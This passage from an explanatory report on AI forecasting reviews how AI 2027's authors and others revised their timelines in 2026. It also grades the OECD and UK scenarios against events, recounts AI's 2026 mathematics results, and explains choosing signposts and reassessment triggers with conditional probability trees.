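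Graders can avoid such generous matching by deciding in advance what would count as a match. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, specifying what evidence would reverse each verdict. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as wrong.

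### How the authors' dates moved

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Both had moved later during 2025. By April the AI Futures Project had moved them earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The main reason was faster growth in time horizons. METR had revised its test, and new models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. On a plain exponential curve, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a year of work requires about 11 doublings, so saving 1.5 months on each brings the date forward by more than a year. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for the Automated Coder from three years to one. That removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

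In August the dates moved only slightly earlier, but the forecasters became more confident. They now had three ways to estimate when coding would be automated, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. For revenue, they noted that a leading company's sales had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, then guessed how much a company would be earning when it reached the milestone. All three methods gave similar dates, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift model before choosing his inputs.

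The forecasters made their largest change in November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, when they concluded that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that other people were revising their dates too. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi still put the chance of such an AI in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thought many people were reacting late, since the leading companies had been describing their internal progress for months.

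Kokotajlo's forecast had therefore moved from 2027 to late 2029 and most of the way back in about a year and a half. Someone who read AI 2027 in April 2025 and ignored every update would still be close to his latest view. The updates still had value, because each responded to evidence and the next evidence could have pointed the other way. But the reversal suggests that a change of a year or two in a forecaster's median should rarely overturn a plan.

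### The OECD and UK scenarios in late 2026

Events have already ruled out a stall in AI progress after 2025. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI can complete four-hour software tasks in 2030, but METR's estimate had reached about 17 hours by April 2026. Even half that figure would be twice the scenario's four hours. The scenario also keeps AI's problem solving at its late 2024 level, which does not fit the mathematics results of 2026.

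On the time horizon measure, AI is ahead of all four OECD scenario classes. The OECD starts from 2.3 hours in late 2025. Its "accelerates" curve does not reach 17 hours until spring 2027, and its "continues" curve takes until about summer 2027. For slow progress, the OECD gives a two-day level in 2030. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, AI would have passed that level by about October 2026, although METR's test can no longer confirm this.

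The OECD's "accelerates" scenario has not yet come true. It also requires AI to match people at nearly all cognitive work, which a fast start does not guarantee. A later stall is still possible too. If investment collapsed in 2027, progress could stop for years, but at a much higher level than the OECD's stall scenario describes. Planners who want to keep a stall scenario should therefore start it from the AI of late 2026. They could also keep a stall in robotics, since the OECD gives robots the same scores in its "stalls" and "slows" classes.

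The UK government's scenarios are harder to rule out. In its slow scenarios, AI progress slows only after 2028, so rapid progress in 2026 is consistent with them, and nobody can check for the slowdown until then.

### Forecasts of slower change

A scenario that expects slow change can fail too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, would not substantially speed up software projects, and would have taken large numbers of jobs in only a few fields. The deadline for these predictions is still a year away. But it also predicted that AI would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident, and the mathematics results have already proved that wrong.

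In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of AI 2027's authors accepted most of that forecast as his median case. He explained that AI 2027 had been roughly an 80th percentile story, meaning that he expected slower progress with about 80% probability. Progress can therefore be slower than a scenario describes and still be faster than its authors expected.

FutureSearch's forecasters had also expected slower progress than the AI 2027 team. They predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in 2032, because they thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would cause delays. In April 2026 they moved the date to 2031. They still considered those obstacles real, but were less sure the obstacles would slow AI much.

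The economist Ege Erdil still expects full automation much later. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that his median is 2040 and that in November 2026 he gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Events so far refute neither view. Second Thoughts argues that explosive and slower forecasts do not differ much until AI becomes very capable. Lifland objected that useful evidence should appear earlier, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is probably an example.

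### The mathematics results

In 2026, AI helped to resolve about a third of the most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months. None of the gradings described here mentions a prediction of this. The OECD's "accelerates" class and the Forecasting Research Institute's "rapid" scenario describe AI doing advanced research, but by 2030. Both were right about the general direction, but neither described mathematics changing so early or so much.

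Ajeya Cotra came closer with two forecasts from January 2026, recounted in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a 20% chance that it would write from scratch a paper that could appear in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

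Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. By mid-August, AI had also settled more than a dozen open research questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra considered the second forecast beaten in spirit, although other people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Across Cotra's ten forecasts, AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, though it was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

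By 2025, a scenario writer could have given a reason to expect AI to advance in mathematics first. AI can practice on proofs that computers check, while planning a wedding, for example, requires dealing with caterers and offers few chances to practice. This reasoning would have supported a scenario in which AI solved famous mathematical problems before it could do most office work, but it would not have shown how many problems AI was close to solving.

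### Signposts and reassessment triggers

Forecasters grade a scenario to see how well it has matched events so far, but planners also need to know what to watch for next. A signpost is an observable event that planners choose in advance because it would show which scenario is unfolding. It becomes a reassessment trigger if they also commit to reviewing a plan when the event happens.

Sarma and colleagues link signposts to the disputes they could help settle. For the dispute over whether present methods are enough for human-level AI, the signpost is whether models still improve across many kinds of task when companies train them with much more compute. For disputes about economic effects, it is how quickly businesses build AI into their work. Their main signpost for takeoff is the share of AI research that AI does. This can mislead, because a company might need more automation just to keep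 progress at its present pace.

The right trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in pre-release tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if nobody can buy it. Job programs can respond to actual layoffs and wages, but governments need to set up the programs years earlier. Research support should not wait for a trigger.

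Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising long timelines: AI completing multiweek software projects, and AI automating more than half of AI research. AI may already have met both, depending on how officials interpret them. Multiplying METR's 17 hours by Redwood Research's factor of 20 for easily checked software tasks gives about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. AI falls well short of that on messier projects. Outsiders cannot measure the share of AI research that AI does.

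A trigger therefore needs to specify the kind of task, the success rate and who does the measuring. Otherwise, officials who do not want to change their plans can argue that the trigger has not happened yet. For example, a government could review its plans when an independent tester finds that AI completes at least half of a set of unfamiliar, month-long software projects without help.

### Choosing signposts with conditional trees

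The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional trees to find useful signposts. Forecasters start with a later event they care about, propose earlier events, and estimate how much each would change the probability of the later one.

Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to replace a leading company's researchers by the end of 2028, and they want a signpost for 2027. The table uses invented numbers to compare three candidates.

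| Event in 2027 | Chance of the event | Chance of the 2028 outcome if it happens | Chance if it does not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes unfamiliar month-long software projects | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20 points |
| AI sets a new record on a popular benchmark | 90% | 41% | 31% | 1.8 points |
| A company announces that it no longer needs human researchers | 2% | 95% | 39% | 2.2 points |

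The software projects move the forecast from 40% to either 60% or 20%, a change of 20 points either way. The announcement would be dramatic but is so unlikely that officials will probably watch for it all year and learn almost nothing. They already expect the benchmark record, so it would hardly change their minds.

If *p* is the chance of the early event, and *a* and *b* are the chances of the later outcome with and without it, the average change is:

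2p(1 − p) × |a − b|

The first part is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening, and the second is largest when the outcome depends strongly on the event. The probabilities also have to be consistent. In the first row, half of 60% plus half of 20% gives the original 40%. A forecaster whose numbers don't add up this way has to change one of them.

Forecasters build the tree by repeating the process on each branch. If AI completes the month-long projects, the best signpost for early 2028 might be whether research at the leading company speeds up. If AI doesn't complete them, forecasters might learn more from whether companies keep increasing their spending on chips.

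People who disagree can use the same method to find which events would bring their forecasts closer together. Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so he presumably expects AI to beat the games too. If it does, neither will have much reason to change his mind about 2029.
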